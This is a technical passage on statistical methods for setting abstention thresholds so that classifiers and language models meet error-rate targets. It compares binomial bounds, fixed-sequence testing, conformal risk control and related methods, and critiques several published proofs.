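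*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) applied the same five steps to a classifier of small photographs (CIFAR-10) that was 92.9% accurate. The candidate thresholds were quantiles of the scores on a separate set of 1,000 images, so the calibration labels could not influence them. With 1,000 calibration images, a 5% error target and a threshold on the entropy of the predicted classes, the classifier answered 84.8% of test images, and 2.05% of those answers were wrong. The measured error was well below the target because the correction covered 315 rules, one for each combination of five scores, 21 thresholds per score and three calibration set sizes.

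This correction requires at least 171 answers without an error. With only 250 calibration images, more than two-thirds would have to score below the cut-off with no mistakes among them, or an even larger share with almost none. A score based on distances between images in the network's internal representation could not certify a 5% error rate with so few images. A designer who had already chosen entropy and one calibration set would need to correct for only 21 thresholds, which lowers the minimum to 118 answers.

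The binomial calculation also requires the answered cases to be independent, which can fail when one input produces many items to check. Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?*, set a confidence cut-off for individual claims in long texts such as biographies, using claims pooled from all the calibration texts. Claims about the same person may well be right or wrong together, so a thousand claims from 20 biographies could carry much less information than a thousand claims from separate ones. A Clopper–Pearson bound that treated them as independent would then be too low.

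### Testing thresholds in a fixed order

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice of threshold as a series of hypothesis tests. For each candidate threshold, the null hypothesis is that its error exceeds α. An exact binomial test rejects this hypothesis at level δ exactly when the Clopper–Pearson bound is at most α. If a method limits the probability of any false rejection across the candidates to δ, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold whose null hypothesis is rejected has error at most α. The Bonferroni correction is the simplest such method.

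*Fixed-sequence testing* avoids dividing δ. The designer orders the thresholds in advance, usually from strictest to most permissive, and tests each in turn at the full level δ. The procedure stops at the first failure and returns the last threshold that passed.

This works because the procedure can choose an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the order passes its test. That threshold is unknown, but it depends only on the population and the order, not on the calibration set. It is therefore a fixed threshold tested once, and it passes with probability at most δ. The guarantee holds even if the error goes up and down as the threshold becomes more permissive, though the procedure may then stop early and lose coverage.

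In the running example, fixed-sequence testing passes every cut-off up to 0.75 and stops at 1, where the bound is 5.3%. Coverage is 72%, compared with 64% for Bonferroni. Angelopoulos and colleagues also found large improvements over Bonferroni in their experiments.

The sequence has to start at a threshold where the model answers enough cases. If the model answers only one calibration case, the bound on the error rate is 95% even when that answer is right, so a sequence that starts there ends immediately. In an experiment on ImageNet photographs with a 15% target, Angelopoulos and colleagues dropped every threshold at which the model answered fewer than 25 of the 5,000 calibration images. A designer who doesn't know where to start can begin at several thresholds and divide δ among them.

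A third approach bounds the error at every possible threshold at once, so the designer can search the thresholds in any way. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) uses such a bound to account for choosing the threshold from the calibration data. Angelopoulos and colleagues found that these uniform bounds performed poorly in practice, because they cover many thresholds that the designer would never choose.

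### The binary search in SGR

Geifman and El-Yaniv's 2017 algorithm, *selection with guaranteed risk* (SGR), sorts the m calibration cases by confidence and tests the threshold in the middle. If the upper bound is below the target, it tries more permissive thresholds next, and otherwise stricter ones. Each test halves the range, so the algorithm makes only ⌈log₂ m⌉ tests (13 for 5,000 cases), each at level δ/⌈log₂ m⌉. It returns the last threshold it tested and the bound there. That last test may have failed, so the designer has to compare the bound with the target. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) uses SGR to decide when to trust software that identifies molecules from mass spectra.

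Geifman and El-Yaniv tested SGR on CIFAR-10 with δ = 0.1%, using about 5,000 images for calibration and 5,000 for testing. The last column of this table gives the Clopper–Pearson bound that follows from their formula and the published calibration results.

| Target | Error on answered calibration images | Test coverage | Test error | Published bound | Bound from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
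| 1% | 0.79% | 78.6% | 0.92% | 0.99% | 1.5% |
| 2% | 1.60% | 84.7% | 1.49% | 1.99% | 2.5% |
| 3% | 2.60% | 89.7% | 2.61% | 2.98% | 3.6% |
| 4% | 3.62% | 93.2% | 3.80% | 3.99% | 4.8% |
| 5% | 4.54% | 96.0% | 4.86% | 4.91% | 5.8% |
| 6% | 5.26% | 97.8% | 5.72% | 6.00% | 6.6% |

All six test errors are below their targets, but the published bounds are tighter than the formula allows for a calibration set of this size. In the 5% row, the system made about 218 errors on 4,805 answered images. With these counts, a bound of 4.91% holds with only about 88% confidence, even for a single threshold fixed in advance. To certify 5% at the stated 99.9% confidence, SGR would have needed a stricter threshold, with an observed error of at most about 3.8%. The results therefore support ranking images by confidence, but they do not demonstrate the stated guarantee.

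The proof has a separate gap. It bounds the error at each of the ⌈log₂ m⌉ thresholds as if that threshold had been fixed in advance, then adds up the failure probabilities, but the calibration data determine the thresholds in two ways.

The first is harmless. Each threshold is the uncertainty score of the calibration case at some rank, say the 500th lowest. If the rank is fixed and there are no ties, the 499 cases with lower scores are still independent draws from the cases below the threshold. The designer only has to leave the 500th case out of the count.

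The second gap is more serious, because the labels influence which rank the search visits next. After the first test, the search goes to one of two ranks depending on how many errors it found, then to one of four, and so on. It tests only 13 ranks, but almost any of the 5,000 could be among them. The proof does not account for this, but this omission does not show that SGR fails more often than promised.

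A designer can close the gap by dividing δ by the number of ranks the search could reach. With 5,000 ranks instead of 13 tests, the highest observed error that could certify a 5% bound would fall from about 3.8% to about 3.4%. Fixed-sequence testing from a preset starting point would avoid this reduction.

### Versions for language models

Several recent methods apply these bounds to question-answering language models. *COIN* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) uses the same rule as Jung and colleagues. It chooses the most permissive threshold such that the upper bound is at most α at that threshold and at every stricter one. Neither method divides δ by the number of thresholds.

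Jung and colleagues prove that the bound holds at any fixed threshold, but they apply it to a threshold chosen from the data, which the proof does not cover. Wang and colleagues justify omitting the correction by noting that the error typically rises with the threshold. The argument for fixed-sequence testing supplies the missing justification in both cases, because requiring every stricter threshold to pass is the same as stopping at the first failure. The designer can even test every observed score, since the point at which thresholds first become unsafe does not depend on the calibration set. The starting point must also be fixed in advance, because otherwise the stricter thresholds include some at which the model answers hardly any cases, and these always fail.

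COIN's experiments used two sets of text questions, CommonsenseQA and TriviaQA, and one set of image questions, MMVet, usually with half the data for calibration and δ = 5%. For Qwen2.5-14B on CommonsenseQA with a target error rate of 15%, COIN kept 85% of the correct answers. Conformal alignment, which bounds the error rate only on average, kept 49%.

With another model, Vicuna-13B, and a 25% target, the version of COIN with Hoeffding bounds appeared to keep more correct answers than the version with Clopper–Pearson bounds (92% against 79%). The looser Hoeffding bound never allows a more permissive threshold on the same data, so the difference probably comes from the scoring, which recorded zero for any trial whose test error exceeded the target. If both versions used the same 100 splits, the Clopper–Pearson version must have exceeded the target in 13 to 21 of them.

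That is more than 5%, but a finite test set also adds noise. At the most permissive threshold that passes, the target is about 1.6 standard errors above the observed calibration error. If the test set is as large as the calibration set, the difference between the two observed errors has a standard deviation of √2 times that standard error. The test error would exceed the target about 12% of the time, even if the bound worked as intended.

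In July 2026, Dong and Shinnou proposed a similar method called CIC in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*. Their theorem is sound for independent calibration cases. It covers a procedure that tests K thresholds fixed in advance, each at level δ/K, and chooses the most permissive one that passes. Their printed algorithm instead tests every observed score in turn at the full level δ and keeps the last one that passes, even if earlier ones failed. Dong and Shinnou describe this as fixed-sequence testing, but fixed-sequence testing would stop at the first failure. They also acknowledge that the exact guarantee applies most cleanly to a preset grid and that scanning all scores calls for another data split or a correction.

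Suppose the score carries no information and the model's error rate is just above 5%, so no threshold meets a 5% target. With δ = 5%, the printed algorithm certifies a threshold if it finds no errors in the first 59 cases, at most one in the first 93, two in the first 124, three in the first 153, or four in the first 181. Each of these outcomes has a probability just under 5%, but the probability of at least one is about 12% and keeps growing as the scan continues. A version that started at the 59th case and stopped at the first failure would certify a threshold less than 5% of the time. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact example in which a similar search breaks an average guarantee.

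A preset grid is easy to find when a score can take only a few values. Dong and Shinnou use semantic entropy with ten sampled answers per question. If the entropy depends only on how many answers fall into each group of meanings, it can take at most 42 values, because there are 42 ways to divide ten answers into groups by size. The designer can list these values before seeing any data and correct for 42 thresholds. For a 5% error target, this correction raises the minimum number of error-free answers from 59 to 132.

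The choice of bound often decided whether CIC could certify a threshold in experiments on TriviaQA, which covered seven models with 100 random splits each. At a 5% target, CIC with Hoeffding bounds found no acceptable threshold on any split for six of the seven models, while with Clopper–Pearson bounds it found one on every split for four of them. At a 10% target, CIC always found a threshold with either bound, but Clopper–Pearson let the models answer more questions. Qwen2.5-3B, for example, answered 52% of questions with Clopper–Pearson and 38% with Hoeffding.

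When a procedure certifies a threshold on only a few splits, those certificates deserve less trust. On CommonsenseQA with a 5% target, CIC with Clopper–Pearson bounds found a threshold for Vicuna-13B on only 14 of 100 splits, and the average test error on those 14 was 5.5%. Even a valid procedure can produce this pattern, because the guarantee limits how often it certifies an unsafe threshold across all calibration sets, including those on which it certifies nothing, but not the share of certificates that are wrong. If no threshold meets the target, a valid procedure with δ = 5% will certify one on at most 5% of calibration sets, but all of those certificates will be false.

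## Controlling error on average with conformal risk control

Certifying the error rate of a particular threshold takes many labels. *Conformal risk control*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2024, needs fewer because it gives only an average guarantee. It works well for joint error, the share of all cases that the system answers wrongly. Its proof fails for selective error, and one published attempt to extend it was wrong.

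### A limit on wrong answers

With n calibration cases, the designer chooses the most permissive threshold at which

(wrong answers + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

If no threshold passes, the system abstains on every case. The added 1 stands for the future case, which the rule counts as a wrong answer in advance.

With 1,000 calibration cases and a target of 5%, the rule allows at most 49 wrong answers, because (49 + 1)/1,001 is just under 5%. The running example's original cut-off lets through 56, so the designer has to lower it, from 1.645 to about 1.48 with the normally distributed log-variances used earlier. This raises the false-stop rate from 5% to 7% and lowers coverage from 91% to 89%.

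Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, restates the proof. It compares the chosen threshold, t̂, with one that nobody could compute in practice:

1. Add the future case and its label to the 1,000 calibration cases. Let t* be the most permissive threshold that gives at most 50 wrong answers among all 1,001.
2. The order of the cases does not affect t*. Because the cases are exchangeable, each of the 1,001 is equally likely to be the future one. With t*, the system therefore answers the future case wrongly with probability at most 50/1,001.
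3. The threshold t̂ gives at most 49 wrong answers on the calibration cases, so it gives at most 50 once the future case joins them. It is therefore no more permissive than t*.
4. Tightening a threshold can turn an answer into an abstention, but never the reverse. If the system avoids a wrong answer at t*, it also avoids one at t̂, so the average joint error is at most 50/1,001.

The argument works for any score, however poor, and any number of thresholds. The rule can also work with little data. If the model makes no mistakes, 19 calibration cases are enough for a 5% target, compared with 59 for a high-probability guarantee at 95% confidence.

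Because the error is controlled only on average, the threshold in use may miss the target. If the 1,000 cases in the example are independent draws, the true joint error exceeds 6% for about 8% of calibration sets. A Clopper–Pearson bound at 95% confidence would allow 38 wrong answers instead of 49.

The same proof covers mistakes of different severity. The designer replaces the number of wrong answers with the sum of their losses, and the added 1 with the largest possible loss. In breast screening, an overlooked tumour could count as 1 and a needless recall as 0.1. The proof requires only that tightening the threshold never increases the loss on any case.

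A system can meet a target for joint error by answering very few cases. If it answers 10% of cases and gets half of those wrong, its joint error is only 5%, but anyone who receives an answer has a 50% chance of getting a wrong one. A model that errs on 4% of cases can also meet a 5% target by answering everything, even if its uncertainty score is useless. In the running example, the tightened cut-off has a joint error of 4.9% but a selective error of 5.5%, which is too high for a designer who has promised that at most 5% of answers will be wrong.

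### Why the proof fails for selective error

To apply the same method to selective error, one can turn the ratio into a sum. Each case contributes a *net loss* of

- 1 − α if the system answers it wrongly;
- −α if the system answers it correctly;
- 0 if the system abstains.

The selective error is then α plus the ratio of the average net loss to coverage, so it meets the target exactly when the average net loss is zero or less. At the running example's original cut-off, with α = 5%, the net losses sum to 56 × 0.95 − 855 × 0.05 = 10.45, or 0.01045 per case. Dividing by the coverage of 91.1% gives 1.1 percentage points, the amount by which the selective error of 6.1% exceeds the target.

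Answering one more case correctly lowers the sum by 0.05, while answering one more wrongly raises it by 0.95. The net loss can therefore rise or fall as the threshold becomes more permissive, so step 4 of the proof no longer holds. Suppose the model is right about the future case, and the case's score lies between t̂ and t*. Tightening the threshold from t* to t̂ then raises the net loss from −0.05 to 0, because the system abstains instead of answering correctly.

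*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) discusses a known fix that replaces each case's loss with its highest value at any stricter threshold. The new loss cannot rise when the threshold tightens, so the proof works again. The fix is useless for selective error because abstaining on everything is a stricter option with a net loss of 0. Right answers therefore no longer offset wrong ones, and no threshold can pass.

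An average guarantee on selective error is also harder to interpret. Controlling the average net loss limits the ratio of expected wrong answers to expected answers, so calibration sets that lead to high coverage count for more. Suppose half of all calibration sets give a threshold with 80% coverage and 4% selective error, and the other half give one with 2% coverage and 30% selective error. The ratio is 4.6%, which meets a 5% target, although the plain average of the two selective errors is 17%.

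### How far one case can move the threshold

Angelopoulos shows that conformal risk control can be used with a loss that doesn't always fall as the threshold tightens, as long as removing one case from the data barely changes the threshold.

The argument again starts from n + 1 exchangeable cases and compares two average losses. The first is the average loss when each case is judged by a threshold computed from the other n. Its expected value equals the expected loss on a future case. The second is the average loss when all n + 1 cases are judged by a reference threshold computed from all of them. If the first exceeds the second by at most β in expectation, the expected loss on a future case exceeds the expected reference loss by at most β. For joint error, the added 1 in the rule makes β zero.

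For selective error, Angelopoulos analyses the most permissive threshold whose observed selective error is at most α. If no two cases have the same score,

β = 2 × max(α, 1 − α) × E[K] / (n + 1),

where K is the largest number of ranks by which removing a single case moves the threshold. With a 10% target, 1,000 calibration cases and an average K of 10, β is 1.8 percentage points.

This bounds the excess net loss, which must still be divided by coverage to get selective error. At 60% coverage, 1.8 points of loss become 3 points of selective error. Angelopoulos's corollary on selective accuracy omits this division. Wang and colleagues point out in their November 2026 paper on stability-compensated calibration that the corollary's stated result does not follow from the loss bound alone.

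K can be large if the ranking has a cluster of confident errors. Suppose the target error rate is 20% and the cases, in order of increasing uncertainty, are 4 right, 10 wrong, 36 right and 10 wrong. The most permissive threshold that meets the target includes the first 50 cases, of which exactly 20% are wrong. Removing one of the 36 right cases leaves 10 wrong out of 49, or 20.4%, so the threshold has to move down 45 ranks, to the fifth case.

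A stable threshold therefore requires a ranking in which the error rate among answered cases crosses the target once and then moves clearly away from it. Angelopoulos tries to make this precise by bounding E[K] with the expected number of ranks at which the running error rate lies in a thin band just above the target. The proof leaves out jumps like the one above, in which the threshold skips a long stretch of failing ranks. In that example, the band contains only 7 ranks, but the threshold moves by 45.

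β can be estimated by resampling the calibration cases. Angelopoulos estimated it at 0.6 percentage points for an ImageNet classifier with 1,000 calibration images and a 10% target. Without correction, the selective error was very slightly above 10%, and subtracting β from the target brought it slightly below. Learn then Test was much more conservative. But nobody has proved that the resampling estimate of β is large enough in a finite sample, so the corrected threshold has no complete guarantee.

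### The LEC counterexample

Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2026), in *LEC*, claimed to control selective error without any such correction. They released the method, whose name stands for linear expectation constraints, in December 2025 and later published it at the machine learning conference ICML. It chooses the most permissive threshold at which the net losses on the calibration cases sum to −1 or less. This is the same as requiring

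(wrong answers + 1) / (answers) ≤ α.

The rule is much more permissive than a confidence bound. On the running example's grid of cut-offs, it accepts a log-variance cut-off of 1.25, where 40 of 845 answers are wrong and 41/845 is 4.9%. Coverage is 85%, compared with 72% for fixed-sequence testing.

The LEC experiments showed similar gains. With a 5% target on TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-14B kept 72% of its right answers using LEC and 62% using Clopper–Pearson bounds. The average error also stayed close to the target. For OpenChat-3.5 on CommonsenseQA, it was 4.97% over 500 random splits, with a target of 5%.

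However, the proof wrongly treats the future case's expected net loss at the chosen threshold as equal to the average over all n + 1 cases at that threshold. The rule picks the threshold because it performs well on the calibration cases, so the future case tends to do worse. The proof of conformal risk control avoids this problem by comparing t̂ with t*, which requires a loss that cannot rise when the threshold tightens. LEC's extension to systems that pass hard questions to a second model relies on the same faulty step.

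In November 2026, three of LEC's authors and five new colleagues published an exact counterexample. Scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the model's answers depend on the score as follows:

| Score | Share of cases | Model's answers | Selective error with the threshold at the top of the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 10% | Right | 0% |
| 0.1 to 0.2 | 10% | Wrong | 50% |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | 40% | Right | 16.7% |
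| 0.6 to 1 | 40% | Wrong | 50% |

With a 20% target, thresholds up to 0.125 and from 0.5 to 0.625 are safe. A calibration set of 25 cases contains only two or three from the second band on average. If it contains none, thresholds between 0.2 and 0.5 can look safe when they aren't.

Wang and colleagues calculated the result exactly by going through all 3,276 ways to divide 25 cases among the four bands. LEC abstains on everything for 54% of calibration sets. Averaged over all sets, coverage is 26.0% and selective error is 20.8%, which is above the target. Read literally, LEC's formula lets the threshold rise to the next observed score, and the error is then 25.0%.

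Angelopoulos's comparison explains the excess. The threshold computed from all 26 cases has an average net loss of −0.0227 on those cases. Leaving out the case under test adds 0.0248, so the average net loss on a future case is +0.0021. Dividing this by the 26% coverage gives the 0.8 percentage points by which LEC misses the target.

The excess of 0.8 points disproves the theorem, but because the problem is artificial, it does not show that LEC is dangerous in general. Wang and colleagues also ran LEC in 60 settings, combining three question sets, four language models and five targets. The average error over 100 random splits exceeded the target in 21 settings, often only slightly. The largest excess was on TriviaQA with Qwen2.5-7B and a 5% target, where LEC answered 2.6% of questions and 7.3% of those answers were wrong.

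### Expanding from a certified threshold

To repair LEC, Wang and colleagues propose SC-LEC (stability-compensated linear expectation control). It first certifies a cautious threshold, then uses that threshold's safety margin to pay for a limited search beyond it. The version with the wider search works as follows:

1. Fix a list of candidate thresholds using scores from a separate set of cases.
2. On a second set, with labels, compute for each candidate a lower bound on its *margin*, which is coverage × (α − selective error). All the bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ.
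3. Start from the candidate with the largest certified margin, η.
4. On a third set of n labelled cases, consider this threshold and the next h observed scores above it. Choose the most permissive one whose observed selective error is at most α, or abstain if none qualifies.

The designer fixes h before looking at the third set. If q is an upper bound on the probability that the starting threshold itself fails the check in step 4, h has to satisfy

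(1 − α) × h ≤ (n + 1) × η × (1 − q).

A future case falls among the h extra places with probability at most h/(n + 1), and if it does, it adds at most 1 − α to the net loss. The condition therefore keeps the average net loss at or below zero even if every additional answer is wrong.

Wang and colleagues tested this on CommonsenseQA with Qwen2.5-32B and a 20% target. The starting threshold answered 67.3% of questions with a selective error of 5.4%, leaving a margin of 9.8 percentage points. After allowing for sampling error, they could typically certify about 8.2 points. In the final search over 2,738 cases, this let the rule answer about 279 more, raising the share of questions answered to 77.5%. Of the extra answers, 23% were wrong, which is above the target, but the overall selective error was 7.8%.

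This model gets 16% of the questions wrong, so it could have met the 20% target by answering all of them. Part of the lost coverage comes from choosing the starting threshold with the largest margin. When Wang and colleagues instead started from the most permissive threshold they could certify, SC-LEC answered almost every question.

On TriviaQA, SC-LEC expanded little or not at all. The table gives coverage at the 20% target, with selective error in brackets. Learn then Test used the same total number of labels as SC-LEC.

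| Question set and model | Starting threshold | SC-LEC | Learn then Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 67.3% (5.4%) | 77.5% (7.8%) | 99.9% (16.0%) |
| ARC-Challenge, Qwen3-8B | 84.5% (3.6%) | 97.7% (8.3%) | 99.6% (9.2%) |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 37.2% (9.9%) | 39.0% (10.4%) | 57.7% (16.9%) |
| TriviaQA, Qwen3-32B | 23.2% (9.1%) | 23.3% (9.1%) | 34.4% (15.8%) |
| TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.4% (12.2%) | 0.4% (12.2%) | 27.9% (15.6%) |

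The models answered only 45% to 61% of the TriviaQA questions correctly, so there were fewer confident right answers from which to build a margin. Poor ranking does not explain the difference, since the AUROC was similar on both datasets (0.79 to 0.84 on TriviaQA and 0.80 to 0.85 on CommonsenseQA). For Qwen2.5-32B, the certified margin was typically 1.65 points, enough for a search of 45 cases. For the other three models, the margin allowed a search of at most one case.

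Learn then Test had higher coverage than SC-LEC in 51 of the 60 settings. In three settings, neither method answered any questions. In the remaining six, all on ARC-Challenge, both answered nearly every question, and SC-LEC's coverage was higher by at most a quarter of a percentage point. The counts were the same when Learn then Test used only the labels from SC-LEC's final search.

Learn then Test also guarantees the error rate of the threshold in use, whereas SC-LEC's probability of 1 − δ covers only the certification of the margin, after which the error meets the target only on average over the final calibration set. A designer who will deploy a single threshold usually wants the guarantee from Learn then Test, which also produced more answers in these experiments.

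### Fixed grids and large samples

Two other proposals from 2026 accept some error above the target instead of searching near a certified threshold. Aldirawi and colleagues fix m candidate thresholds in advance and apply the original rule of conformal risk control, even though the loss may rise and fall as the threshold changes. An unsafe threshold can again pass by luck, but this becomes rare as the calibration set grows. Suppose 100 candidates each have a true loss of 10% and err independently, one more never errs, and the target is 5%. With 100 calibration cases, the rule selects an unsafe candidate about 91% of the time. With 1,000 cases, it almost never does.

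For independent draws and losses between 0 and 1, they prove that the average loss exceeds the target by at most

D = √(ln(2m) / 2n) + 1 / (2√(2n × ln(2m))),

provided that the last candidate, which the rule falls back on if none passes, has a true loss within the target. With 100 candidates, D is 5.6 percentage points for 1,000 calibration cases, 1.8 for 10,000 and 0.56 for 100,000. They also construct problems in which the rule's excess shrinks no faster than √(ln m / n), so a better proof could improve the constants but not the rate.

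To meet the original target exactly, the designer can aim for α − D, but the fallback then has to meet this lower target. For selective error, the loss in this formula is the net loss plus α, which equals α when the system abstains on everything. Full abstention therefore misses the lower target and cannot serve as the fallback, so the designer needs a threshold already known to have a margin of at least D. In the running example with a 5% target, no threshold has a margin above 1.7 points, so even 10,000 calibration cases would not be enough. The tests in the previous section can certify the same target with 1,000 cases. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* controls the loss of sets of candidate answers on accepted cases, which is a different problem despite the paper's title.

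In *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, Lin and Dong (2026) require the observed net loss per case, plus a small correction, to be at most zero at the chosen threshold and at every stricter one. This rule guarantees a selective error at or below the target only as the calibration set grows without limit, and only if the system keeps answering some minimum share of cases. With a 15% target, they report average errors of 14.3% on conversational questions (CoQA) and 13.8% on medical questions (MedMCQA). Their method exceeded the target on about half as many random splits as LEC did.

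The rule as printed cannot have produced these results, because it would abstain on every question. With 1,000 calibration cases, the correction is 0.85/1,001, or about 0.00085. The strictest threshold that allows any answers allows only one, and even if that answer is right, the net loss per case is −0.00015. The sum is above zero, so this threshold fails, which also rules out every more permissive threshold. Starting the check at a preset threshold that allows more answers would avoid the problem, as in fixed-sequence testing.

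## Bounding missed stops and false stops directly

A designer may want to promise that a system will stop at least 95% of the model's mistakes, or that it will withhold at most 5% of the right answers. The missed-stop rate depends only on cases the model gets wrong, and the false-stop rate only on cases it gets right, so the designer can calibrate each one on that class of cases alone. The limit then holds even if the model starts making more mistakes, as long as the scores within the class keep the same distribution. Limits on selective error and joint error may not hold in that situation, because those two rates rise when mistakes become more common.

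### Limiting false stops with right answers

With n calibration cases that the model gets right, the designer sorts their scores from lowest to highest and puts the cut-off at rank

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉.

For the 900 right answers in the running example and a 5% limit, this is the 856th lowest score. As in the earlier example with 99 cases, this cut-off limits the false-stop rate only on average. To keep the rate within 5% for 95% of calibration sets, the designer has to use the 866th lowest score instead. That lowers the average false-stop rate to 3.9% but raises the missed-stop rate from 56% to about 60%.

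Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, apply this idea to language models. They express a score's rank as a *conformal p-value*:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (n + 1).

With a single score, stopping whenever p ≤ α is the same as using the cut-off above. P-values are more useful for combining several scores with different units. If a system used four scores and stopped whenever any p-value was at most 10%, it could withhold up to 40% of right answers. Li and colleagues sort the p-values from smallest to largest and compare each with a stricter limit. For four scores and a 10% target, the limits are about 1.2%, 2.4%, 3.6% and 4.8%, before a small safety margin. The system therefore stops if one score is very unusual or if all four are moderately unusual.

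The guarantee depends on what counts as a right answer. The calibration set includes a question only if at least 18 of 20 sampled answers resemble the reference answer. A question that the model gets right 17 times out of 20 counts as likely to produce hallucinations, so stopping on it does not count as a false stop.

### Limiting missed stops with failures

To limit missed stops, the designer needs a cut-off below most of the failures, so it goes at the k-th lowest of n recorded failure scores. The rank k follows from a short argument:

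1. Let q be the score below which a share α of all future failures fall. The missed-stop rate exceeds α only if the cut-off is above q.
2. The k-th lowest recorded score is above q only if fewer than k of the n recorded failures fall below q.
3. If the failures are independent draws, each falls below q with probability α, so the number that do has a binomial distribution.

The probability of choosing a cut-off that breaks the limit is therefore

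Σ_{j=0}^{k−1} C(n, j) αʲ (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ʲ,

and the designer picks the largest k for which this is at most δ. With 100 failures and a 10% limit, the probability is 2.4% for k = 5 and 5.8% for k = 6. At 95% confidence, the cut-off therefore goes at the fifth-lowest failure score. If scores can tie, the system should answer only below the cut-off, not at it.

Tong, Feng and Li (2016) derived this condition for classifiers in general in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*. Neyman–Pearson classification limits the more serious of two errors and, within that limit, makes the other as rare as possible. Their method works with any score, but it requires failures that were not used to train the score. By default, it trains the score on half of the examples of the more serious class and sets the cut-off with the other half.

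They also simulated the shortcut of choosing the most favourable cut-off whose observed error rate is within the limit. Over 1,000 datasets of 1,000 cases each, this kept the true rate at or below 5% only about half the time, and cross-validation did no better. Their own rule did so at least 95% of the time. Researchers still recommend the shortcut. For example, *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) suggests reading the cut-off from an ROC curve computed on a separate set of samples.

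In *FactTest*, Nie, Hou and colleagues (2024) applied the binomial rule to language models, using only questions that the model had answered wrongly. With a 5% limit, the missed-stop rate exceeded the limit in nine of 78 combinations of model, dataset and score, and was never higher than 6.9%. Some rates above the limit are to be expected, since the test sets are finite and the guarantee allows a few bad calibration sets.

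However, meeting the limit also meant withholding many right answers. On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, OpenLLaMA-13B gave the right answer 42% of the time. With the best score, 84% of the answers it still gave were right and the missed-stop rate was 3.3%. These figures imply that it answered only about 12% of the questions and withheld about 76% of its right answers.

A useless score can satisfy the limit too. On FEVER, a fact-checking benchmark, LLaMA-7B had a missed-stop rate of 3.9% with semantic entropy computed from five sampled answers. But its accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 36% to 29%, which implies that it withheld about 97% of its right answers, slightly more than it would have by stopping at random.

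### The number of failures needed

The most cautious available cut-off is the lowest failure score, for which the binomial condition becomes (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ, as it did for selective error with no mistakes. At 95% confidence, a 5% limit again needs 59 cases, but here they must all be failures, and a 10% limit needs 29. At 90% confidence, a 5% limit needs 45. Tong and colleagues give the same numbers but swap the 29 and the 45. With fewer failures than the chosen limit and confidence require, the system has to abstain on everything.

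Collecting 59 failures takes about 590 labelled cases on average if the model errs one time in ten, and about 5,900 if it errs one time in a hundred. To be 95% sure of finding 59 failures at the higher error rate, the designer needs about 720 cases. The better model needs more labels because allowing 5% of its errors to be missed is a stricter standard overall, with a joint error of 0.05% compared with 0.5% for the worse model. A designer who would accept a joint error of 0.5% could allow half of the better model's errors to be missed.

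Calibrating on more failures also reduces the number of false stops, because the cut-off can be less conservative. The table shows this for the running example's score at 95% confidence. The false-stop rates are medians over possible calibration sets.

| Recorded failures | Cut-off for a 10% limit | False-stop rate | Cut-off for a 5% limit | False-stop rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | Lowest score | 69% | None | 100% |
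| 59 | 2nd lowest | 66% | Lowest score | 78% |
| 100 | 5th lowest | 57% | 2nd lowest | 74% |
| 1,000 | 85th lowest | 45% | 39th lowest | 61% |
| Unlimited | Exact 10% point | 41% | Exact 5% point | 56% |

A guarantee that holds only on average needs fewer failures. If the cut-off is the k-th lowest of n failure scores, the missed-stop rate averages k/(n + 1) across calibration sets, so 19 failures are enough for a 5% limit. With 100 failures and a 10% limit, the designer can use the tenth-lowest score instead of the fifth-lowest, but the true missed-stop rate then exceeds 10% for about 45% of calibration sets.

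Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, use an average guarantee for systems that warn drivers of danger. They argue that it suits individual drivers, who will rarely face more than one collision, better than it suits a company with a large fleet, because many of the fleet's warnings could fail together. They recommend about 30 dangerous examples for a 5% limit. They argue that a high-probability guarantee needs far more data, but their calculation uses Hoeffding's inequality, which requires 600 failures for a 5% limit at 95% confidence, whereas the binomial condition requires only 59.

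Even an average guarantee can require many false stops when failures are very scarce. Luo and colleagues prove that with n failures, any rule that uses only the order of the scores and guarantees a missed-stop rate of α must have a false-stop rate of at least 1 − (n + 1)α. With nine failures and a 5% limit, the false-stop rate is at least 50%, however good the score is. Setting the threshold at the lowest of the nine failure scores guarantees a missed-stop rate of at most 10%. To reach 5%, the system has to stop at random on half of the cases it would otherwise answer.

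In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025) have a person watch a robot and end each run that becomes unsafe. The system then warns whenever the robot gets too close to a state where the person ended an earlier run. The researchers use the same small set of failures to determine both the score and the cut-off, instead of splitting it in two, and justify this with a separate proof. With 25 unsafe runs, the smallest miss rate they could guarantee on average is 1/26, or 3.8%.

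Recorded failures must also be a fair sample of all failures. Many organisations find mistakes mainly by reviewing cases on which the system already abstains, and those all have high scores. The data would then lack the lowest failure scores, which determine the new cut-off. A designer needs to label a random sample of all cases, including those the system answered confidently.

### Pairs of targets that no cut-off can meet

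With a single threshold, setting the cut-off to limit missed stops also determines the false-stop rate. In the running example, holding missed stops to exactly 5% requires a log-variance cut-off of −0.145, which gives a false-stop rate of about 56%. Holding false stops to 5% requires the original cut-off, which gives a missed-stop rate of 56%.

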